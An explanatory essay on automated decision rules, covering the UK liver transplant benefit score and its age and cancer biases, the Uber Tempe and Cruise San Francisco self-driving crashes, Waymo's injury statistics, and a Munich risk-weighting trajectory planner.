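One of the scheme's aims, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, is to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers. The formula counts only the first five years after a transplant. Two patients who would both live at least that long get the same credit for the transplant, even if one would live for another ten years and the other for another fifty. The score's objective is therefore misspecified because it omits the later years, just as the maintenance worker's risk was omitted in the tunnel case.

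Suppose that doctors knew exactly how long three patients would live.

| Patient's age | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Gain with a 5-year limit | Gain with a 20-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 35 | 2 | 17 |
| 25 | 12 | 40 | 0 | 8 |

A transplant would add 32 years to the 30-year-old's life and 12 to the 65-year-old's, but with the five-year limit, the 65-year-old scores twice as high. Both would live more than five years after a transplant, so their scores depend only on how soon they would die without one.

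With a 20-year limit, the 30-year-old moves ahead. A ten-year limit would make no difference, because both patients would outlive that as well. In this example, the order changes only when the limit passes 15 years. A longer limit doesn't always favour the youngest patient. The 25-year-old comes last under both limits, because this patient would live 12 years without a transplant and so has at most eight years to gain even under the 20-year limit.

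In 2024, researchers published an estimate of how much the real score favours older patients. They calculated scores from the ages and blood tests of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who had attended the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combined with representative synthetic data. The median scores are below.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
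| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all of the difference between the scores comes from the first row, where the predictions for life without a transplant differ by 598 days. The predictions for life after a transplant differ by 26 days. The two age groups' scores overlapped little, with three-quarters of the younger patients scoring 1,095 or less and three-quarters of the older ones scoring 1,116 or more.

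The groups were equally ill by the usual blood-test measures. Both had a median of 56 on UKELD, the British scale of liver disease severity, and patients normally need at least 49 to join the waiting list. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49 could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* He told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. His claim is slightly stronger than the Edinburgh figures support, though they show why he made it.

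A 65-year-old may well die sooner than a 30-year-old with the same blood test results, and a score that ignored this would be wrong about both. But a threefold difference in predicted survival is large, and the researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. If the software overestimates how long younger patients can wait, that error adds to the disadvantage they already face from the limit. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank patients with a different severity score, did not favour either age group.

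A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients," it wrote in its official response, quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. It added that young adults would have to compete directly with all other adults, and that a long wait could mean losing careers and families. The developers had chosen five years because they lacked data for a longer period. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers discussed the limit as a weakness in a 2024 article but did not mention its effect on young patients.

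In April 2025, seven patient organisations made the same complaint in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often appears in people's twenties or thirties. The groups pointed out that more data was now available and asked for more weight on the years after the fifth.

A longer limit would bring the objective closer to the stated aim, but it would require harder predictions. Statisticians would have to estimate how long today's patients would live without a transplant over 20 years, when hardly anyone stays on the list for even a few years. For survival after a transplant, they could use real 20-year results, but only from operations done two decades ago. A longer limit would also harm different patients. In the invented example, the 65-year-old with one year to live would lose the liver to someone who could wait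 three years.

### How cancer appeared to lengthen life

Until October 2022, the score also contained an error unrelated to the limit. The software predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without the cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so having liver cancer moved a patient down the list.

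The methods paper for the revision, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), helps explain how this could happen. The statisticians had built one model of survival on the waiting list for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. Each model started from a survival curve for a reference patient, then raised or lowered the risk of death according to age, blood tests and other factors. The original models used 3,859 patients without cancer and only 660 with it. Because the two curves came from different patients, nothing in the method ensured that adding cancer to a patient's record would shorten the patient's predicted survival.

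The data were also thin for the later years of each five-year prediction. Few patients are still waiting after two years, because most have received a transplant, died or left the list by then. Doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients, so those who stayed on the list looked healthier than the group as a whole. The statisticians corrected for this by giving some patients more weight than others, but the corrected estimates had wide margins of error.

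Changing the reference year also shifted the survival curve substantially. The first version of the score treated every patient who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in the earliest year of data, which was 2009 for cancer and 2006 for other diseases.

Some patients with cancer can wait longer because their livers still work fairly well. High bilirubin is a sign of a failing liver, and in the methods paper the average level was 22 for patients with cancer and 62 for those without. A reader who replied to Narayanan and colleagues cited a letter in *The Lancet* which argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. These points could justify a low average score for the group, but they do not explain why a patient with a tumour should have a longer predicted life than a patient without one who has the same blood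 test results.

Because of the error, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score during the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension for Covid, although they made up between 16% and 20% of the adults who joined the list. They could still get a liver that a centre allocated itself. Narayanan and colleagues note that the fault was not obvious from the models' coefficients. It became clear only when researchers ran simulated patients through both models and compared the results.

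The scheme's monitoring committee had noticed how few offers these patients received, and in November 2019 NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisers agreed to set up a working group. The group compared 14 simulations based on patients on the list in 2018 and 2019. It looked at deaths and removals from the list, total life-years, and how often a patient with cancer ranked first.

The revised score came into use on 4 October 2022. The new analysis included 1,387 patients with cancer, more than twice as many as before, and treated new patients like the most recent ones in the data. For years beyond the recorded outcomes, the working group agreed to use survival curves that it had estimated from other registries and existing knowledge. This was probably better than using a curve that made cancer look protective, but it makes the predictions for later years depend partly on expert judgement. The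 revision kept the five-year limit. In April 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked for people with cancer.

### Deaths on the waiting list

The scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, defend it by its results in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They first simulated three ways of ranking patients: by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the best overall results on deaths and life-years. After the scheme began, deaths on the waiting list fell during its first two years, patients lived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplants did not worsen.

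The ninety-month review gives results over a longer period. The table shows outcomes for adults on the non-emergency list, by the year they joined. "Died" includes patients whom doctors removed from the list because their condition had worsened.

| Year of joining, from 20 March | Transplant within one year | Died within one year | Died within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
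| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not given |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year only) |

The early improvement looks real. The share of patients who had a transplant within a year was almost the same in 2016/17 and 2019/20, but the share who died or were removed from the waiting list fell from 11% to 8%. More of the livers probably went to people who would have died without them.

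The improvement in two-year outcomes has mostly disappeared. Before the scheme, 12% to 14% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within two years. This fell to 9% at first, but it has been between 11% and 14% since. More of the one-year improvement has lasted, partly because about a quarter of recent patients were still on the list after a year, compared with 14% to 19% before the scheme. Some of those still waiting died in the second year.

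These figures do not show that the score stopped working. Covid disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, and the share of patients who receive one within a year has stayed near 60% since. If fewer people get livers, more will die under any ranking, and the old system might have done worse in the same conditions. National sharing began on the same day as the score, so nobody can tell from the figures which of the two saved lives. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the score is better than the old system at finding patients in danger, that national sharing sent more livers to regions with many such patients, or both.

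Preventing deaths on the waiting list is a reasonable aim, and it justifies some preference for older patients. Someone with nine months to live may not get another chance at a transplant, while someone with more than two years often will. The Edinburgh researchers report that after 2018 a larger share of livers went to older patients and death rates on the list became equal across ages. The median age of adults joining the list has stayed at about 55, so a change in who needed transplants is unlikely to explain the shift.

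This defence supports ranking patients by need, but NHS Blood and Transplant said it was ranking them by benefit. The median predictions for life after a transplant were nearly the same for young and old patients, so the post-transplant half of the formula did little to separate them. If need is the real aim, a simpler score could be used to rank patients openly by need, and patients could argue about whether that was the right aim.

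The score also leaves out the harm that illness does during the wait, because it counts every day alive on the list as a full day of life. One patient who contributed to the 2025 joint statement received a liver at 39, after more than three years on the list. By the second year, the patient was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa.

### What doctors could change

A surgeon can always refuse a liver. The policy makes the recipient's surgeon responsible for deciding whether the risks of a particular organ are worth taking, given the danger of waiting for another. But a surgeon who refuses it for one patient can't choose who gets it next, because a centre may accept a named offer only for the patient named in it. If the centre declines, the liver passes to the next patient on the list, who may be at another hospital.

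A doctor who believes that the score has underrated a patient can therefore do little about it. New test results can raise the score if the patient has become sicker, but the policy describes no way for a doctor to raise it by disputing the prediction. The policy mentions mechanisms for "exceptional cases" that the guidelines do not cover, but does not say what those mechanisms are. The rules for the emergency list are more flexible, and a surgeon who wants to take a liver out of turn can ask the surgeons whose patients are ahead.

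In November 2023, a *Financial Times* investigation, summarised by Narayanan and colleagues, reported that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal. It described the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web app, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculated the score. By trying different inputs, she could see how much her age counted against her.

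The score does not allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. The nearest centre can give one to any suitable patient on its list, including a young patient with a low score. In *NLOS*, its response to a later review of the scheme, PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. They carry about twice the usual risk of failing after transplant, so some younger patients can avoid a long wait only by accepting a riskier organ.

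NHS Blood and Transplant can change the rules for everyone, and has sometimes done so quickly. On 27 March 2020, as Covid spread, it let centres give a liver offered for a named patient to any of their patients, then restored the normal rule on 9 July. In September 2019, an untested software change affected how many patients appeared in the ranking, and staff removed it after eight days. The cancer error lasted four and a half years, even though the monitoring committee could see that few offers were reaching those patients. Correcting it required collecting new data, rebuilding the models and agreeing on what a better ranking would look like.

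### The review of the scheme

In 2025, a committee led by the liver specialist Doug Thorburn reviewed the whole scheme. According to PSC Support's 29 September response to the draft recommendations, the committee proposed a new score based on need, which would add other clinical factors to UKELD and include quality of life. Age would no longer enter the calculation as an "unadjusted variable". People with cancer and variant syndromes would join everyone else in a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. The committee also proposed a calculator for people to work out their own scores, and an appeals process, which PSC Support wanted immediately.

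A score based on need would not have to predict life after a transplant, so the five-year limit would matter much less. NHS Blood and Transplant would give up its direct estimate of life-years gained, but that estimate is already poor for anyone likely to live well beyond five years.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest other remedies. Statisticians could gather more and better data, or keep the score but require the ages of recipients to match a distribution the public considers fair. The second option would mean stating openly how many livers each age group should get. Narayanan and colleagues also consider removing age from the formula, but do not favour it.

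Deciding whether to count age would be difficult under a need-based score too. If older people die sooner than younger ones with the same test results, leaving age out would understate their risk of death, and some would die who would have received a liver under the present score. The word "unadjusted" suggests that the committee wanted to limit the effect of age without necessarily removing it. Quality of life would also be hard to measure. PSC Support agrees with the draft that doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in this setting.

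In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe, a doctor in Leeds, had served on the working group behind the 2022 revision and co-written a letter to *The Lancet* about the cancer error. The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which used age as an input.

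PSC Support has reason to worry about delay. In its response, the charity says NHS Blood and Transplant had failed for more than five years to make changes to the scheme that its own advisers had agreed. PSC Support wants centres to keep their freedom to allocate livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new score is in use and has proved fair.

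## Two self-driving car crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

NHS Blood and Transplant had years to correct the cancer error in its liver score, but people may have only a second or two to step in when a self-driving car's software misjudges what is happening around it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman because it did not react in time, although its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman and stopped, but then drove on with her trapped underneath when it should have stayed where it was.

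### Changing labels in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, a wide road with a 45 mph speed limit. Uber's car, a Volvo running the company's own driving software, was approaching in the right-hand lane with a test driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

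| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
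| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal it assigned based on the object's label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

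Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most label changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If a label lasted for a second reading, the software had a short track, but it also assumed that she was heading where a vehicle or bicycle would go, and predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. A line through all her positions since the first detection would have shown her crossing the road.

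Even if the software had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian, that might not have been enough. It assigned goals to pedestrians only when they were near a crosswalk, although it could project their path from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. NTSB concludes that the design made no allowance for people who cross elsewhere. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Signs directed people to use it, but a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath to the place where she crossed. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch of road, though a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. Pedestrians may have been uncommon there, but the design in effect set the base rate of people crossing there at zero.

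At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. Three-tenths of a second later, it could no longer steer around the object, and it treated the situation as an emergency.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for emergencies. During the pause, the software held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the test driver took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because the software sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and the car might make extreme manoeuvres in response.

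Needless hard braking can hurt people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, later investigated Cruise's cars for braking too hard and counted four injuries in the reported crashes in its closing note. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not attribute these rear-end crashes to false alarms, but they show that a car that stops suddenly depends on the driver behind paying attention.

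Uber also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, and required it to build up gradually. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop, so Uber's car needed to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently, leaving the emergency to the driver, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

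The one-second pause was therefore probably not the rule that did the most harm. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and could no longer stop within its braking limits. If Uber had removed only the pause, the driver would have heard the alert a second sooner and the car would have begun to slow gently. If the car had instead braked hard from that moment, with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph rather than 39 mph.

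Together, these rules reduced false alarms but increased misses, and whether that was sensible depended on the driver. Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless hard stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in the car behind, and that prompt braking in a real emergency saves a pedestrian who would otherwise have a 50% chance of dying. Under the formula for the decision threshold, the car should brake at once if more than 1 alarm in 500 is real. If a test driver would prevent 95% of those deaths without the software's help, automatic braking saves far fewer additional lives, and the threshold rises to 1 in 25. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, the car should therefore hold back only when the driver is attentive.

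The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She had received no warning during the previous five seconds, when she could still have stopped the car. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after.

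The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but Uber rarely looked at the recordings.

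### The pullover in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco against the signal when she stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise taxi with nobody inside was travelling at about 18 mph. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted copy of the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

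The taxi began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before it reached the woman, and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again one-twentieth of a second later, dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's software chose the car's response to a collision by estimating its severity, based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a severe frontal collision and pull over in the outermost lane after a less severe side collision. The software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user. Exponent therefore finds that difficulty identifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the response.

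The software misidentified where the car had hit the woman. It calculated the point of impact from its latest tracking data, but she was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only her raised leg. Her leg was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side collision.

An error in the car's map added to the problem. The taxi had stopped in the outermost lane and didn't need to pull over, but the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software looked for a better place to stop. If either the map or the software's estimate of the point of impact had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

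The software never recognised that someone was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because her body resisted its movement, making one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which combines the timelines from the engineering report and a law firm's report.

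Koopman and Exponent differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes in its summary that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. Koopman points to a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's report showing that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. At that moment she was 21.5 feet ahead and the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph. If it had braked at 0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity, it would have stopped about two feet short of her with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, but hit her with a delay of 0.3 seconds.

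Koopman's criticism of the earlier seconds is easier to accept. The taxi sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software was predicting that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but it did not consider a collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her except for brief moments.

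### What staying still would have cost

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects to the name because the risk only has to be lower than if the car kept driving, not minimal. A car can reach this condition by stopping in its lane, but pulling over is usually better, since other drivers can run into a car stopped in the lane and emergency vehicles may need to get past it.

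Cruise had particular reason to worry about blocked roads. In August 2023, a line of its taxis stopped in San Francisco and blocked traffic, and the city had complained repeatedly that the taxis obstructed fire engines and ambulances. NHTSA investigated the stalled cars along with the hard braking, and said both could increase the risk of a crash. Pulling over is probably the right rule after a minor collision with another car, when everyone's position is clear.

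In this case, however, the software had recorded a collision with something it treated as a person, and it no longer had a reliable position for that person. Suppose that staying stopped in the lane for a minute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and that driving off with someone underneath has a 1 in 2 chance of making that person's injuries much worse. If the two injuries count equally, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 5,000. The first two probabilities are guesses, but even if both were wrong by a factor of ten, the car should still stay still after a collision like this one.

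The car could also have found out more by waiting. A remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff, whatever the pressure to clear the road, and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known. Exponent similarly says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

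Waiting would have helped only if the remote staff had understood what they saw. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one operator saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. Even so, the centre described the event as a "minor collision", and Koopman finds no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander called them. Rescuers had to free the woman with heavy equipment, so a longer wait would have blocked the lane for much more than a minute, but a crash like this would have closed the lane anyway.

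### The trade-offs in the rules

The investigations do not show that either car's software added up lives or compared the expected injuries from different actions. Some researchers have designed driving software that explicitly divides risk between road users, but Uber and Cruise used fixed rules. Cruise's software came closer to an explicit calculation because it graded collisions by the likelihood of injury, but the grade only determined which of the engineers' preset responses the car used.

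The rules still favoured some people over others. Uber's rules protected the people in the car and behind it from needless hard stops, but increased the risk to anyone who was really in the road. Cruise's pullover rule protected other traffic while putting anyone hidden close to the car at greater risk. An explicit calculation would have forced Uber to state how many needless stops it would accept to save one pedestrian, whereas it could set a one-second pause and a braking limit without giving that number.

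In both crashes, the software failed to use what it had already recorded about the person. Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Cruise's software had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute but lost her when her position mattered most.

In both crashes, the better choice was to stop and stay stopped. That meant acting in Tempe and waiting in San Francisco, so neither acting sooner nor waiting longer is always right. But a car that stops whenever its software is unsure will often brake needlessly and block the road, as Cruise's cars did. A rule to stop when unsure would also need exceptions, since a car should not wait for advice on a railway crossing.

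### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, and a week later the governor of Arizona suspended its permission to test self-driving cars in the state. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and let the braking build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, a second person rode in the car, and Uber monitored the drivers' attention.

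Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that it would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before. Uber had already studied this crash, so the test shows little about other cases. Uber also said that false alarms had not become more frequent without the pause, but its evidence came from cars driving at no more than 25 mph.

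The NTSB does not assign legal blame. It recommended that companies send a safety assessment to the federal regulator before testing on public roads, and that Arizona require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers. The city replaced the brick pattern on Mill Avenue with rocks, which made it much harder to walk across the road there.

Cruise's legal trouble arose more from its account of the crash than from the crash itself. According to an official's declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), a Cruise employee told him the day after the crash that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The employee did not mention that the car then drove another 20 feet with the woman underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise gave a similar account to some other regulators.

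Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. Cruise played or tried to play a full video, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. The firm found no proof of intent to mislead, but it interviewed only Cruise's staff and contractors, not the officials. According to Luu's detailed notes on the firm's report, the safety and engineering teams also raised the question of taking the fleet off the road that day, but the chief executive and chief operating officer refused.

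On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company then stopped driving nationwide and recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, a car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that cars with the new software would stay still in similar cases. The chief executive resigned, other senior staff left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. By January 2024, Cruise was cooperating with inquiries by the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

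### Injury rates of driverless fleets

Two crashes cannot show whether self-driving cars injure more people than human drivers do. The largest set of figures for 2025 and 2026 comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

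| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The results are similar to earlier ones. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious or fatal crashes over the first 220 million miles, to the end of March. At 56.7 million miles, in a paper accepted by a scientific journal, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction in crashes with any injury ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Among crash types, the smallest reduction was in rear-end collisions, where injury crashes were 48% lower.

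The figures come from Waymo, which runs the cars, but it must report these crashes to the federal regulator and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that change, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment does not explain most of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The serious-injury figures do not include this adjustment.

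The choice of drivers for comparison matters more. The average includes drunk and tired drivers, and drivers of old cars with few safety features. Waymo says there is too little data on how far sober, attentive people drive to calculate a crash rate for them. A city choosing between robotaxis and ordinary traffic can reasonably use the average, but a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a stricter comparison. The comparison also leaves out freeways, covers cities with little snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day.

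Waymo's comparison leaves out some harms because it counts only crashes in which something touches its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If one of its taxis blocks an ambulance, or stops so abruptly that two cars behind it swerve into each other, the figures exclude anyone hurt as a result. The cautious rule that would have helped in both Tempe and San Francisco can cause such harms. The comparison also groups deaths with serious injuries, so it gives no separate estimate of lives saved.

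Waymo's results also do not apply to other companies' cars. Quinn Emanuel's report describes the San Francisco crash as Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses, human drivers would average about 1.7 such crashes over five million miles, and they would have one or none about half the time by chance. Cruise had therefore not driven far enough to show that its cars were any safer for pedestrians than human drivers.

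## Self-driving software that divides risk between road users

Uber and Cruise used fixed rules, but some researchers have written driving software that explicitly weighs the danger to one person against the danger to another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, describes a planner, the part of the software that chooses where the car goes next. The planner estimates how much each possible path would endanger each person nearby, then uses a published formula to compare the paths.

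### How the planner scores a path

The planner treats risk as an expected value. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision, p, by the harm that the collision would do, H:

R = p × H

A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The planner then calculates p, the probability that the car will be in the same place as that road user at the same time.

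Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, whose directions differ by an angle α, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is the speed at which they meet, and the lighter one absorbs most of it. If a car of 1,500 kg and a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle meet at 30 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The planner converts the change into harm with a curve fitted to American crash records:

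H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ come from the crash records, and c_area depends on where the impact occurs. H is the estimated probability of a serious injury. One version of the curve applies to people inside vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists. The model excludes property damage, age and gender. It also does not rank death against lifelong disability, which Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide for everyone.

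A collision could happen at several points along a path, and the probabilities at those points are not independent. The planner therefore uses the highest value of p × H along the path as each road user's risk. It then calculates four quantities from the risks of all n road users.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | sum of all R_i, divided by n |
| Inequality, J_E | sum of the differences \|R_i − R_j\| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs |
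| Worst possible harm, J_M | (largest H_i)^γ, with γ at least 1 |
| Responsibility, J_R | sum of all r_i × R_i, divided by n |

It combines them into one cost, in which each w is a weight that the designer chooses:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The third term is meant to protect whoever is worst off, an idea taken from Rawls. It depends only on how badly someone could be hurt, regardless of how likely that is. Serious collisions are usually improbable, so the designer can raise γ, which shrinks the term because H is at most 1.

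The last term reduces the weight of people who helped create the danger. Each person's responsibility, r, can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so everyone's risk still counts. A road user can acquire responsibility by breaking traffic rules, driving something heavy, or having had more room to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. This is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

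The 2022 paper prints the responsibility term without dividing it by n, but its explanation only works if the term is divided. Without the division, in a scene with ten road users, anyone with an r above 0.1 would count negatively, and the car would improve its score by endangering them.

The planner also has a cap, the maximum acceptable risk. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and must choose from the best level available. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. Among paths that meet every requirement, the planner also counts travel time and comfort. If no path does, it minimises only the risk cost. The cap cannot rule out every dangerous path, because the car has to do something even when all its options are bad. Designers also cannot set the cap to zero, because a car that accepted no risk could never move.

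Geisslinger and colleagues leave the cap and the weights for society to decide. That decision is still hard, but the formula makes it explicit.

### A passenger and a cyclist

Suppose a car has two possible paths. On path A, its passenger has a 0.010 chance of dying and a nearby cyclist has a 0.030 chance. On path B, the passenger's chance is 0.025 and the cyclist's is 0.020.

| Rule | Path A | Path B | Choice |
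|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 0.040 | 0.045 | A |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off person | 0.030 | 0.025 | B |
| Smallest difference in risk | 0.020 | 0.005 | B |

Path A results in fewer expected deaths, while path B spreads the risk more evenly and lowers the risk to the cyclist. Driving data cannot show which rule for choosing between them is right.

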